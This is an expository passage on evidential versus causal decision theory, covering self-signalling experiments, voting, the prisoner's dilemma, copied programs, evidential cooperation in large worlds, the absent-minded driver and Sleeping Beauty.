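People can use risk, as well as ignorance, as an excuse not to give. In an experiment by Exley, people chose between a certain sum and a lottery that might pay nothing. They were as averse to risk when both options paid a charity as when both paid themselves. But they became more averse to risk when they could keep the certain sum and the charity would get the lottery. They became less averse when the charity would get the certain sum and they would get the lottery. Both changes favored the option that paid them. The pattern was stronger in people who had also avoided information in the hidden-information game, which suggests that the two behaviors have a common cause.

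Similarly, Exley and Kessler found that people rarely made mistakes in simple addition when a mistake would favor one charity over another, but made many when it would favor themselves. In another study, dictators handed their decision to an agent, chose agents with a record of favoring the dictator, and reported feeling less responsible for the result. This is evidence that the excuses work on the people who make them and not just on onlookers, since a fully rational self-signaller would count her choice of agent against herself.

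One experiment suggested that people who can gain by treating someone selfishly convince themselves that he has been selfish too, but follow-up studies generally found no such change in belief.

People can also change what they remember afterwards. Two teams found that dictators remembered their past choices as fairer than they were, or remembered fair choices more accurately than unfair ones. Neither bias appeared when a computer had made the choices. Florian Zimmermann gave people feedback on an intelligence test and asked about their rank either immediately or a month later. Both good and bad news changed their beliefs at first, but after a month the bad news had almost no effect. When he unexpectedly multiplied the reward for an accurate answer by ten, people who had received bad news took more account of it, so they had not simply lost the memory.

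### After a good deed or a bad one

If people learn about themselves from what they do, what they learn should affect what they do next. Psychologists use the term moral licensing for behaving worse after a good deed, and moral cleansing for behaving better after a bad one. Bénabou and Henkel explain both by self-image. A person who has behaved well has a good opinion of herself and can let it fall somewhat, while someone who has behaved badly tries to restore hers.

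The example of the passers-by and the beggar shows that this explanation needs a further condition. Generous people gave with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.3. The amount of her self-image at stake in a choice is the probability she would assign to being generous if she gave, minus the probability she would assign to it if she refused. The table shows how her first choice changes the amount at stake in her second.

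| Belief that she is generous at the start | At stake in the first choice | At stake in the second, if she gave | At stake in the second, if she refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24 points | 11 points | 45 points |
| 20% | 33 points | 48 points | 14 points |

As the theory predicts, a woman who starts out confident has less reason to give again after giving, because she is then so sure of herself that a refusal would hardly matter. After refusing, she has much more reason to give. The pattern is reversed for a woman who starts out doubtful. Giving leaves her with a good opinion of herself that is worth defending, while refusing leaves her with little to lose, like the smoker whose first lapse turned into a binge. So self-signalling predicts licensing and cleansing in people who think well of themselves, and consistency or giving up in people who don't. Cleansing becomes more likely in both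 groups if people mind a very bad opinion of themselves more than they enjoy a very good one.

Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues had people play sixteen dictator games in a row and found that those who gave more in one round tended to give less in the next, while those who gave less tended to give more. In another experiment, participants rolled a die in private to determine how much money they could share. Those who cheated on the roll were then more generous with the money. In a field experiment with over 1,500 workers, those who learned that the firm was giving 5% of its wage bill to charity on the workers' behalf shirked and cheated more.

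Each of these results can be explained without self-image. Someone who has a rough total in mind for sixteen games will give less after a large gift to stay within it. A cheat may share more because the money came easily, and workers may have thought that shirking would do little harm to a firm with so much to give away. Bénabou and Henkel cite only studies that found licensing or cleansing, so their list can't show how often researchers have looked for these effects without finding them. The table also allows a good deed to lead to either more or less generosity, which makes the theory hard to refute unless experimenters measure people's opinions of themselves beforehand.

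### An inner audience or an absent one

Experimenters can remove every real observer, but people may still behave as if someone were watching. Wolff (2025), in *Self-Image, Self-Signaling, and the Socially Adapted Mind*, argues that the self-image people want is best seen as the reputation they want. What looks like self-signalling in the laboratory, he argues, comes from a psychology adapted to the social incentives of everyday life, which carries over into contrived situations. On this account, a dictator who does not press the button would be following a habit that serves her well in everyday life, where "I didn't know" is often a good excuse.

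Some evidence supports this. Grossman and Hua cite evidence that ignorance can protect people from others' blame. In two experiments that Bénabou and Henkel describe, people rated their own performance more highly if they knew beforehand that they would have to persuade someone of their ability, and the higher opinion made them more persuasive. Grossman and van der Weele say that their model is technically similar to models of social signalling. Its formula would be the same if the observer were a neighbor, so we can't tell who the observer is from how well the model fits the data.

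Armin Falk's mirror experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether people behave well to protect their self-image. People could earn money by letting another person receive a painful but harmless electric shock. Fewer of them took the money when they could see themselves in a mirror or on live video. Seeing themselves may have made them think about what kind of person they were, but seeing a face might equally have triggered a habit of behaving well in front of others.

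A defender of self-image can answer that Wolff may be right about the motive's origin, but that people may now care about their self-image even when no reputation is at stake. They may have come to care about it because it helped their reputation, much as people probably like sweet food because sugar helped their ancestors survive, though someone who eats a cake today wants the taste.

The defender can also point to cases in which an audience weakens the behavior. In one study, Pakistani men could earn about a fifth of a day's wage by ticking a box to thank the American government. Between a quarter and a third refused when their answers were anonymous, and fewer refused when their answers were public. In another study, customers who could pay what they wanted paid more when they were anonymous than when they had to pay the seller directly. If these people were only following habits that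 protect their reputation, we would expect a real audience to strengthen the habit. Wolff could reply that the effect depends on the audience, since the men might have learned to refuse among friends who disliked America and then met different observers in the experiment. This reply works less well for the customers, because sellers presumably like to be paid more.

People's reluctance to learn private facts about themselves is also hard to explain as concern for reputation. In an experiment on intelligence, participants who had come to believe that they ranked near the bottom would learn their exact rank only if someone paid them. Finding out would have changed only their own beliefs. Wolff might say that people who stay hopeful are better at impressing others later. Even if hope helps their reputation in this way, they would still be avoiding the information to protect a belief about themselves.

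Even if self-image is a motive of its own, it may be a weak one. Nicolas Bottan and colleagues asked a large sample of Americans to make hypothetical choices that traded income against how rich they would feel or appear. In their preferred estimates, participants valued self-image at most 19% as much as social image. Bénabou and Henkel suspect that the design understates the value of self-image, partly because a participant could feel richer only by making other people poorer, which she might dislike for their sake.

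If Wolff is right, a lukewarm dictator gains nothing from ignorance in a double-blind experiment, where her reputation is safe whether she looks or not. A causal reasoner could still benefit from a habit of not looking, because outside the laboratory she can rarely be sure that nobody will find out what she knew.

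## The voter and the twin prisoner

On a rainy election day, a voter may think, "If I stay home, people like me will too." She treats her decision as evidence of what her party's other supporters are deciding, rather than of her own character, so deciding to stay home would be bad news about the result. One vote hardly ever changes who wins a national election, but her decision may be evidence about millions of votes.

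In the second experiment of their 1984 paper, Quattrone and Tversky tested whether this thought makes people more willing to vote. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters decide an election. According to the student notes on Wikisum, the students imagined that they supported Party A in a fictional country, where each of two parties had 4 million supporters and 4 million other voters were independent. Under one theory, both parties' supporters turn out at equal rates, so the independents decide the election. Under the other, the independents split evenly, so the party that gets more of its supporters to the polls wins.

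A student's vote adds one to Party A's total under either theory. But students who had read that party supporters decide the election were more likely to say they would vote, and more likely to think that their decision would affect other supporters of Party A.

We can calculate how much the news might be worth. Suppose that half of all elections are lively for Party A, with 55% of its supporters voting, and half are dull, with 45% voting. Party B's turnout is always 50%. Party A then wins lively elections by 200,000 votes and loses dull ones by 200,000. A supporter who votes should put the chance of a lively election at 55%, and one who stays home should put it at 45%. If a victory is worth 100 to her and the walk to the polls is worth −5, voting has a V of 55 − 5 = 50 and staying home has a V of 45. She should therefore vote under EDT but stay home under CDT, because one vote cannot change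 the result when the margin is 200,000.

If independents decide the election, a party supporter's vote is equally strong evidence of high turnout in both parties, so it is not evidence about who will win. Rain, for instance, keeps supporters of both parties at home. The evidential argument for voting therefore works only if she resembles her own party's supporters more than the other party's.

This reasoning also works only if she can't tell directly what kind of election it is. If elections are lively because supporters feel enthusiastic, she knows whether she is enthusiastic before she decides, so her vote gives her no further evidence about turnout. Real voters also have polls and newspapers, so few can learn much about an election from their own decision to vote.

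The students may not have been reasoning evidentially. Someone who reads that her party's supporters decide the election may feel that she ought to do her share, whatever her vote is evidence of. And if the students believed that their decision would affect other people's, they were mistaken about causes, and a follower of CDT with the same belief would vote too. The Wikisum notes raise a simpler objection, that people may not do in real elections what they say they would do in imaginary ones.

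In a 2004 paper, Joachim Krueger and Melissa Acevedo proposed that the decision to vote has two self-centred sources, the voter's illusion and a belief that one's own vote matters. They found that people who project their own choices onto others more strongly are more inclined to vote and more willing to contribute to a public good. This fits Quattrone and Tversky's account, though people who have already decided to vote may expect others to join them because that makes the trip seem worthwhile.

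### Bias or sound inference

Psychologists first treated projection as an error. In a 1977 experiment, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Eat at Joe's". Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused estimated that only 33% would, so at least one group had to be wrong. Ross and his colleagues called this pattern the false consensus effect.

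The psychologist Robyn Dawes answered that both groups could be reasoning well. Suppose a student starts out thinking that the share of people who would wear the sign is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Her own decision is a sample of one, so by Bayes' rule, agreeing should raise her estimate of that share from one half to two thirds, and refusing should lower it to one third. The students' estimates were close to those figures.

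A sample of one matters much less once there is other evidence. If our student also knew how twenty other people had answered, her own answer should move her estimate by only about four percentage points, as much as any stranger's. But Krueger and Russell Clement found in 1994 that people gave their own answers more weight than other people's, even when they knew how others had answered. In election surveys, committed supporters of opposing candidates regularly differ by 20 to 30 points in how likely they think each candidate is to win, though both sides can read the same polls. Wishful thinking or the company people keep may explain some of that gap, but Dawes's argument can't explain one so large between well-informed people.

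So projection is reasonable when we know little about others, and people probably project too much when they know more. But Dawes's argument is about what to believe, and a two-boxer can accept all of it. After choosing to stay home, she would update her opinion of other voters but still deny that this gave her a reason to vote.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The same question arises more sharply with only two people. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating, and each wants only the best result for herself. Each gets the following payoff.

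| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. A causal reasoner holds q fixed, so cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, whatever q is.

A player who thinks that the other is like her should not hold q fixed under EDT. Let r be the chance that they make the same choice, whichever choice she makes. Then

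V(cooperate) = 3r + 0 · (1 − r) = 3r

V(defect) = 1 · r + 5 · (1 − r) = 5 − 4r

Cooperating is better if 7r > 5, which means the chance of matching choices must exceed 5/7, or about 71%. Dawes's student, whose only evidence about other people is her own choice, would put that chance at two thirds, so she should defect, though by a small margin. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator fell from 5 to 3.5, the threshold would fall to 7/11, or about 64%, and she should cooperate.

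David Lewis argued in a 1979 paper that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem. Suppose that each prisoner may take $1,000 and that each gets $1 million if the other doesn't take her thousand. Each prisoner's choice then plays the role of the prediction for the other, and leaving the thousand corresponds to one-boxing. EDT favors leaving the thousand if the chance that both choose alike exceeds 50.05%, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. Lewis thought that one should take the thousand in both cases.

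The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought rational players should cooperate. He argued in *Scientific American* in 1983 that if the dilemma has a rational answer, all rational players will find it, so each of them is in effect choosing between everybody cooperating and everybody defecting. He called this superrationality, and tested it on twenty friends. Each friend sent in one choice, which was played against each of the nineteen others, with our payoffs in dollars. If all had cooperated, each would have got $57, and if all had defected, each would have got $19. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, and the six who cooperated got $15 each.

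This result is awkward for superrationality, because Hofstadter had picked people he thought would reason well. Either the defectors reasoned badly, or good reasoning doesn't lead everyone to the same answer. The result also illustrates when a choice is evidence about others. Before the letters came in, a friend who had no idea how the rest would choose could treat her own choice as evidence about theirs. Once she knew that about 30% of such people cooperate, she could learn nothing more about them from her own choice.

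### What players do

Many people cooperate in experiments even when they play a stranger only once. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2012), in *Evidential equilibria in static games*, explain this by evidential reasoning, by which they mean treating one's own actions as diagnostic of what others will do. They add a social projection function to ordinary game theory, which maps each act a player might choose to what she then expects others to do. Our r is a simple example. If the function gives the same expectations for every act, she chooses the best reply to a fixed belief, as in ordinary game theory, and defects in the prisoner's dilemma. They also allow players to project onto an ingroup but not an outgroup, as the voter has to do.

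In a 1992 study by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, 3% of players cooperated when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other had cooperated, and 37% when they didn't know what the other had done. If people cooperated only out of kindness or fairness, we would expect the last figure to lie between the other two. The result makes sense if some players treat their own choice as evidence about the other's, because players who already know what the other did don't need that evidence. Shafir and Tversky suggested that these players act as if they could influence the other, though they don't believe they can. Another possibility is that people facing uncertainty don't work through both cases and so never notice that they would defect in each.

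In *Perceptions of Self and Other*, Krueger and Acevedo compared evidential reasoning with concern for one's image. Cooperators saw themselves as more moral than defectors did, but not as less competent. Players who projected their own attitudes onto others were also more likely to cooperate, independently of concern for reputation and self-image. As with the voters, the direction of cause is unclear. Being trusting may lead a player both to cooperate and to assume that others share her attitudes.

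Kindness is the main rival explanation. Krueger (2008) doubts that it can make cooperating the dominant choice in the dilemma, because players would have to care more about others than about themselves. That seems to overstate the concern needed with our payoffs. A player who gives the other's money two thirds of the weight of her own is indifferent between cooperating and defecting if the other cooperates, and prefers to cooperate if the other defects. With slightly more concern, cooperating dominates. But two thirds is still a lot of concern for an anonymous stranger, and projection doesn't require any concern for the other player.

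*Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* also claims that the theory correctly predicts how cooperation changes with the payoffs. We saw this when the threshold fell from 5/7 to 7/11. But a moderately kind player would respond in the same direction, so the prediction doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

People may also follow EDT only in part. Under EDT, a player's choice can be evidence of what a partner does, whether the partner acts earlier or later. Cashman and Prelec, in *Causality and Self-Signaling in Economic Games*, think that behavior in their real-time games is consistent with self-signalling if players draw conclusions only forwards in time. Such players might treat their own choice as a sign of what a partner will do next, but not of what he did a minute ago.

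### A perfect copy

Experiments with strangers leave r uncertain. We can remove the uncertainty by supposing the player is a deterministic computer program. Somebody copies it, takes the copy far away, and gives both programs the same inputs. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself, and neither cares how much the other gets. If the programs run without error, they must make the same choice. Suppose each also has a whiteboard. Whatever one writes on its board will also appear on the other's, because the other writes it at the same moment.

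Both programs would be much richer if they sent the money. EDT therefore favors sending it, while CDT favors taking the thousand, since neither program can affect what the other does. If a program initially thinks its copy is 99% likely to take the thousand, a causal calculation gives $10,000 for sending the million and $11,000 for taking the thousand. Yet the program can expect to get neither amount, since it knows it will receive a million if it sends the money and only its thousand if it doesn't.

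A causal theorist can reply that U compares what two acts would add to whatever the agent is already going to get, and was never meant as a forecast. On this comparison, taking the thousand adds a thousand. If someone objects that this leaves causal reasoners poorer, the theorist can give the same reply Lewis gave about the boxes.

It is harder to explain why the program should consider a case in which it does one thing while its copy does another. The laws and the starting state rule that case out. Causal theorists answer that the same laws and starting state rule out every act except the one the program will perform, so any deliberation in a deterministic world has to consider impossible cases. That is true, but when I wonder what would happen if I made a sandwich, I can imagine some small difference in my past, and it doesn't matter where the difference lies. For the program it matters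 a great deal, because a difference before the copying would have changed the copy as well, while a later one would not. CDT assumes the later difference, and its defenders need a reason for doing so other than that it gives the causal answer.

Arif Ahmed removes the copy in his case *Betting on the Past*. Let P be the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is better by $9 in either case, and nobody can now affect the past, so Ahmed argues that CDT favors it. But if the world is deterministic, P is false for everyone who takes Bet 1, so they lose $1, and true for everyone who takes Bet 2, so they win $1.

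A causal theorist will object to the phrase "makes P false". Some readers feel that taking Bet 2 brings it about that P is true, in which case CDT can favor Bet 2 after all. This seems natural for a proposition that amounts to "you will take Bet 2", but P is about the past, so accepting this view means accepting that choices can bring about facts about the past. Joyce has instead questioned whether someone who is sure of all this still faces a genuine decision.

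We think the copy is the best case for EDT in this group, because nothing in it rewards irrationality or depends on a mysterious predictor. It is also very far from the voter. Small errors in the copying, or a different-colored hat for each program, would lower r a little, and with these payoffs r could fall almost to one half before EDT changed its recommendation. Ordinary people who merely resemble each other may be well below that. (A causal reasoner who suspects that she may herself be the copy can also have reason to cooperate, but that reason comes from uncertainty about where she is.)

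### Strangers in a very large universe

Nobody on Earth has a near-copy, but Caspar Oesterheld argued in a 2017 paper, *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, that our choices may still be correlated with those of distant agents who reason much as we do. The universe may be infinite, or at least far larger than the part we can observe, and if it is large enough, it probably contains very many such agents. Light from us will never reach them, but if a program's choice is evidence about its copy's choice, ours may be evidence about theirs. Supporters call the resulting policy evidential cooperation in large worlds.

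The argument concerns people who care about what happens in places they will never see. A stranger outside the observable universe can't help someone who wants only her own comfort. But if she wants there to be less suffering anywhere, he may be able to reduce it where he is. He may care more about beauty, which she may be able to promote. Both get more of what they value if each gives some weight to the other's values, although neither will ever learn what the other did.

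Suppose a selfish act adds 10 to the agent's own values and nothing to another group's, while a cooperative act adds 6 to her own and 7 to the other group's. ("Selfish" here means only promoting one's own values, which may be entirely altruistic.) Agents in the other group face the same choice in reverse. Let a be the expected number of agents with her values, counting herself, who will cooperate if she does but not if she doesn't. Let b be the corresponding number in the other group.

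Each of the a agents costs her values 4 by cooperating. Each of the b agents adds 7 to them. Under EDT she should therefore cooperate if

7b > 4a

A causal reasoner counts only herself, so for her a is 1 and b is 0, and cooperating loses 4.

Suppose that her choice makes any other agent with her values 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate. The table shows the results for different numbers of agents and different effects on the other group.

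| Agents in each group | Effect on each agent in the other group | a | b | 7b − 4a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 points | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 points | 1,001 | 1,000 | 2,996 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 points | 1,001 | 600 | 196 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 1,001 | 500 | −504 |

The first two rows show why the size of the universe matters. The agent's certain loss from her own act is half of the total loss when each group has only a thousand agents, but a negligible share when each has a million. Weak correlations are then no obstacle, because dividing both effects by ten leaves their ratio unchanged, and with enough agents only the ratio matters.

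The last two rows bear on the main objection to Oesterheld's argument, which is that we are better correlated with people who share our values. The objection is right about the direction. An exact copy of the agent shares her values, so it adds to a and not to b. But the formula shows that a difference is not enough. If the groups are equally large, her influence on people with other values has to be less than 4/7 of her influence on people with her own before cooperation stops paying. (By "influence" we mean only that her choice is evidence about theirs.)

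Whether it is less than 4/7 depends on what produces the correlation. If people with different values can use the same method of reasoning, they may think about this dilemma in nearly the same way, since they all face much the same question of whether to help other value systems. But someone who already cares a little about everything will find cooperation more attractive than a fanatic will. Her choice may then be good evidence of what other tolerant people will choose and almost no evidence of what fanatics will, so the groups she can expect help from may have values rather close to hers. Such groups also have less to gain from trading with one another, because each was already doing part of what the others want.

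### Terms of trade

The other group has to find cooperation worthwhile too. Suppose there are 1,000 agents with one set of values and 100 with another, and that everyone makes the same choice. If all act selfishly, the majority's values get 10,000 and the minority's get 1,000. If all cooperate, the majority's get 6 · 1,000 + 7 · 100 = 6,700 and the minority's get 6 · 100 + 7 · 1,000 = 7,600. Cooperation is better for the minority but worse for the majority. A majority that works this out will refuse, so an agent in the minority can't expect any help in return for her own.

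One deal suits both groups. If the whole minority cooperates but only one in ten of the majority does, the majority's values get 9,000 + 600 + 700 = 10,300 and the minority's get 600 + 700 = 1,300. But nobody can propose this deal, so every agent has to guess how large each group is, what its members want and which division of the gains the others will settle on.

Johannes Treutlein models this as a bargaining problem between agents who are unsure of one another's values and circumstances. He shows that to reach an outcome that nobody could improve without harming someone else's values, the cooperators must all maximize the same weighted sum of their values. In our example, if a point for the minority's values counts 4/7 as much as a point for the majority's, members of the majority are indifferent between their two acts, and members of the minority should cooperate. Those weights are compatible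 with any share of the majority cooperating, including one in ten. Different weights would divide the gains differently.

Supporters hope that some policies are natural enough for many agents to arrive at independently, such as promoting the combined values of everyone who adopts the same policy. This might work even if the agents have very different acts available. But that policy doesn't specify how to combine the values, and agents who combine them differently may each think they are cooperating while giving the others less than those others expected.

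William MacAskill and colleagues argued in 2021 that someone who doubts EDT may still have reason to follow it in large-world cases, because much more is at stake if it is true. With the figures in the second row of the table, cooperating gains 2,996 if EDT is right and loses 4 if CDT is right. If we may weigh these amounts like ordinary outcomes, a probability of about 0.13% for EDT is enough to justify cooperating. Many people distrust arguments that favor a theory they think absurd because more would be at stake if it were true. Someone who finds EDT fairly plausible can accept Oesterheld's argument without this reasoning, but a convinced causal theorist probably can't.

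Weak correlation can seem to raise a similar worry. Suppose each of a million agents is 0.1 percentage points more likely to cooperate if she does. If the effects on them are independent, she can be practically certain that her cooperation goes with about a thousand extra cooperators. If instead there is a 0.1% chance that all million depend on the same thing as her choice, and otherwise none do, the expected number is the same, but there will almost certainly be no extra cooperators. The formula gives both cases the same value, though a cautious person might want to treat them differently.

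### When the reasons are already known

Correlated agents choose alike for some reason, and an agent who knows the reason may learn nothing further from her choice. Suppose that half of all people are trusting and half are wary, and that each player in our first prisoner's dilemma always faces someone of her own type. When they go by feel, trusting people cooperate 90% of the time and wary people 10%. A player who doesn't know her own type should expect the other player to match her choice with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This is above 5/7, so under EDT she should cooperate.

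| What she knows about herself | V(cooperate) | V(defect) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.46 | 1.72 |
| That she is trusting | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| That she is wary | 0.3 | 1.4 |

If she learns whether she is trusting or wary, she should defect either way. Her partner is 90% likely to cooperate if she is trusting and 10% likely if she is wary, and her own choice no longer changes either probability. This is the tickle defence again, and here it makes followers of EDT worse off. If both players examine themselves and then calculate, both defect and each gets 1. A follower of EDT who foresees this has a reason not to examine herself.

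With a perfect copy, however, anything a program notices about its own reasoning is also true of the copy's, and both will take the same last step. The program's choice therefore remains evidence about the copy's choice until it has decided.

Distant strangers are probably more like the trusting players. Suppose that people who accept Oesterheld's argument generally act on it. Someone who has just found it convincing already has the good news that minds like hers find it convincing. Acting on it adds only the evidence that her follow-through provides about theirs. This may be very little, but it has to be weighed against a loss that also shrinks, since her effect on people with her own values gets smaller for the same reason. In the limit, a falls to 1 and b to 0, which is the causal reasoner's case. How close a reflective person comes to this limit depends on how well she understands her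 own decisions, and as we saw with the smokers, people may not understand theirs very well.

### Who can influence whom

A follower of EDT sometimes wants evidence about correlations. Finnveden, in *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, distinguishes evidence that predictably shrinks an agent's influence from evidence that may raise or lower it but leaves it the same on average. The trusting player's self-knowledge is of the first kind. Finnveden argues that agents will give up a little to get evidence of the second kind if it could show whether a deal is worth making.

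He measures Alice's influence on Bob by how much more probable she thinks Bob's act is if she performs the corresponding act than if she doesn't. This influence needn't be mutual. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are in a circle, and each sees what one neighbour has done before acting. Alice's choice can hardly be evidence about Carol's, which she has already seen, but it can still be evidence about Bob's, which she hasn't. If everyone's view is like hers, Alice can influence Bob, Bob can influence Carol, and Carol can influence Alice, but not the other way round.

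Each of them may pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Suppose that the influence is 0.5 where it exists and zero elsewhere. Each should then help the person who can influence her or him. If Alice helps Carol, who can influence her, Bob's corresponding act is to help Alice. Alice's choice makes this 50 percentage points more likely, so its expected value to her is 0.5 · $3 − $1 = $0.50. If she instead helps Bob, whom she can influence, his corresponding act is to help Carol, which does nothing for Alice.

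In our formula, this means that an agent can expect no help from people whose choices are independent of hers, and that she should help those whose choices are evidence about hers. When there are two groups that influence each other equally, the people she should help are also the people she can expect help from. In a larger universe, help may have to pass around a long circle of people, and if the circle is broken anywhere, the last person in the chain has no reason to give.

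Finnveden then lets Alice pay 10 cents to learn whether she has complete influence over Bob or none, which are equally likely. She can pay another 10 cents to learn whether Carol has complete influence over her or none. Bob and Carol have the same options, and everyone commits to a policy before learning anything. The table gives Alice's expected gains if her policy is evidence about Bob's.

| Alice's policy | What she pays | What she receives | Gain |
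|---|---|---|---|
| Always help Carol | $1.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Help Carol only if Alice can influence Bob | $0.60 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Help Carol only if Carol can influence Alice | $0.60 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

The third policy serves Alice better than the second, although the second looks like common sense because she gives nothing when she can expect nothing back. Under the second policy, Bob gives only when he can influence Carol, and half the time he can't, even when Alice's choice settles his. Under the third, Bob gives whenever Alice can influence him, and those are exactly the cases in which her policy affects him. So she should pay to learn about Carol's influence on her rather than her own influence on Bob.

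However, she shouldn't let Carol's estimate take account of what Alice has actually done, since Carol can't influence a choice she already knows about. A distant civilization that somehow had a complete record of our history would be in that position. Our choices might be evidence about its choices, but it would get nothing from us by promoting our values, so we would have no reason of this kind to help it.

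Timing also matters when an agent can bind her future self or build a successor. Finnveden has Alice and Bob each choose a program to play for them in a game where paying $1 sends the other player $10. Alice can pick a program that always defects or one that cooperates because it is correlated with a similar program that Bob may pick. If Alice's choice of program is no evidence about which program Bob picks or what it does, she should pick the defector, because the other program would spend her dollar without making her any more likely to receive $10. So a follower of EDT who could rewrite her own motives would keep cooperating with those whose choices were already correlated with hers at the time of the rewrite, and would ignore any correlations that the new motives created.

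## The absent-minded driver and the simulated chooser

If somebody copies a program, neither of the two resulting programs may have any information about which one it is. A person who forgets what she has done can be in a similar position, because she may face the same choice twice and not know whether this is the first time or the second. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) used the example of an absent-minded driver to show how much trouble this causes for ordinary planning.

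The driver is sitting in a bar, planning his drive home. To get home, which is worth 4 to him, he has to leave the highway at the second junction. If he leaves at the first, he ends up in a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The junctions look the same, and he knows that when he comes to one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

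He therefore can't plan to turn off only at the second. If he always turns off he gets 0, and if he always drives on he gets 1, so he plans to drive on. But when he reaches a junction, it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so turning off has an expected value of 2. However, if he is a driver who turns off, he would have done so at the first junction, so this must be the first and he should drive on. His choice is evidence about where he is, and each conclusion he draws from it gives him a reason to choose differently.

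He can do better by leaving it to chance. If he drives on with probability p at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

Tossing a coin at each junction is worth 1.25. The best plan is to drive on with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Some time later he comes to a junction. He knew that he would, and he wants the same things as before, but he can now ask which junction it is. Over many trips with this plan, he would reach the second junction two thirds as often as the first, so he gives the first a probability of 0.6. Suppose he keeps that belief and asks which value of p would be best from here on. He has to maximize

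0.6 · (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 · (4(1 − p) + p)

which is 1.6 if p is 2/3 but 1.8 if p is 1/3. So it seems that he should now drive on only one time in three. Yet a driver who followed this advice at every junction would average 1 per trip, no more than if he never turned off.

He would revise the new plan too. With p at 1/3 he would seldom reach the second junction, so he should assign probability 0.75 to being at the first, which makes 1/2 the best value of p. The only plan he would not revise in this way is to drive on with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19.

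### What the driver controls

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They hold that the driver controls only what he does at the junction he has reached, and should treat what he does at the other one as given. Suppose he assumes that he drives on there with probability 2/3. He is then at the first junction with probability 0.6 and at the second with probability 0.4. Turning off gets him 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, so it is worth 0.4 · 4 = 1.6. If he drives on from the first junction, he reaches the second, where his plan is worth (1/3) · 4 + (2/3) · 1 = 2. If he drives on from the second, he gets 1. Driving on is therefore also worth 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 1 = 1.6.

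So he has no reason to abandon his plan. If he expected to drive on more than 2/3 of the time, turning off would look better, and if he expected to drive on less often, driving on would look better. Paul's deliberation about the psychopath button settled at 8.4% in a similar way, but the driver's 2/3 is also the best plan he could have made in the bar.

When he revised the plan, he mistakenly applied the new value of p to the junction ahead of him but not to the one behind him. If he will reason the same way at the next junction, he would also have reasoned that way at the last one, and would have been less likely to get past it. His belief of 0.6 still assumes the old plan. The other two calculations are consistent, because in the bar he changes p for both junctions, and on the reasoning of Aumann and colleagues he changes it for neither the junction ahead nor the one behind.

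Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a best plan always passes the test of holding one's other behavior fixed, though they don't think this is the right way to reason in every case. Some bad plans pass it too. A forgetful person who has to make two matching choices can settle on the worse pair, because changing either choice alone would make things worse still. But Board found in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* that a best plan can fail the test with stranger kinds of forgetting, as when a driver would recognize the first junction but cannot rule it out when he is at the second.

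### Sleeping Beauty

The test also depends on the driver's belief of 0.6 that he is at the first junction. He turns off there on one trip in three, and on the other two he passes it and reaches the second. He could instead form his belief by assigning a probability to each kind of trip and then dividing it equally between the junctions on that trip. That gives the first junction a probability of 1/3 + 1/2 · 2/3 = 2/3. Driving on is then worth 1.67 and turning off 1.33, so he would no longer want to follow the best plan.

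Philosophers discuss these two ways of counting in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that makes her forget Monday. Halfers say that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, because she knew on Sunday that she would wake up and has learned nothing about the coin. Thirders say 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of her awakenings would follow heads. A driver who gives a probability of 0.6 to being at the first junction is counting like a thirder, and one who gives it 2/3 is counting like a halfer.

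Piccione and Rubinstein don't say which is right, but they point out that a halfer can lose money. Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, somebody offers her a bet that pays $1.10 on heads and costs $1 on tails. If she thinks heads and tails equally likely and considers only this one bet, she will accept. But after tails she accepts twice and loses $2, so she loses an average of 45 cents. She could avoid the loss by becoming a thirder, or by remaining a halfer and taking into account that if the coin landed tails, accepting now means accepting on both days, as a follower of EDT would.

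### Inside the predictor's simulation

Even a causal reasoner might take one box in Newcomb's problem if she is unsure where she is. A very good predictor might simulate the chooser in detail and watch what she does. The simulated chooser would see the same boxes and think the same thoughts, so the chooser could not be sure she was the real one.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explain how this changes the causal calculation. If she is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If she is the real chooser, taking one box costs her $1,000. At even odds, taking one box is better by

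0.5 · $1,000,000 − 0.5 · $1,000 = $499,500

A one in a thousand chance of being in the simulation would be just enough to justify taking only one box. She doesn't have to treat her act as a sign of anything, because it has an ordinary effect on the result whether she is the real chooser or the simulated one. But she has to want the real chooser to have the money. If she cared only about what happened to her, and suspected that she would vanish when the simulation ended, she would have nothing to gain from filling someone else's box.

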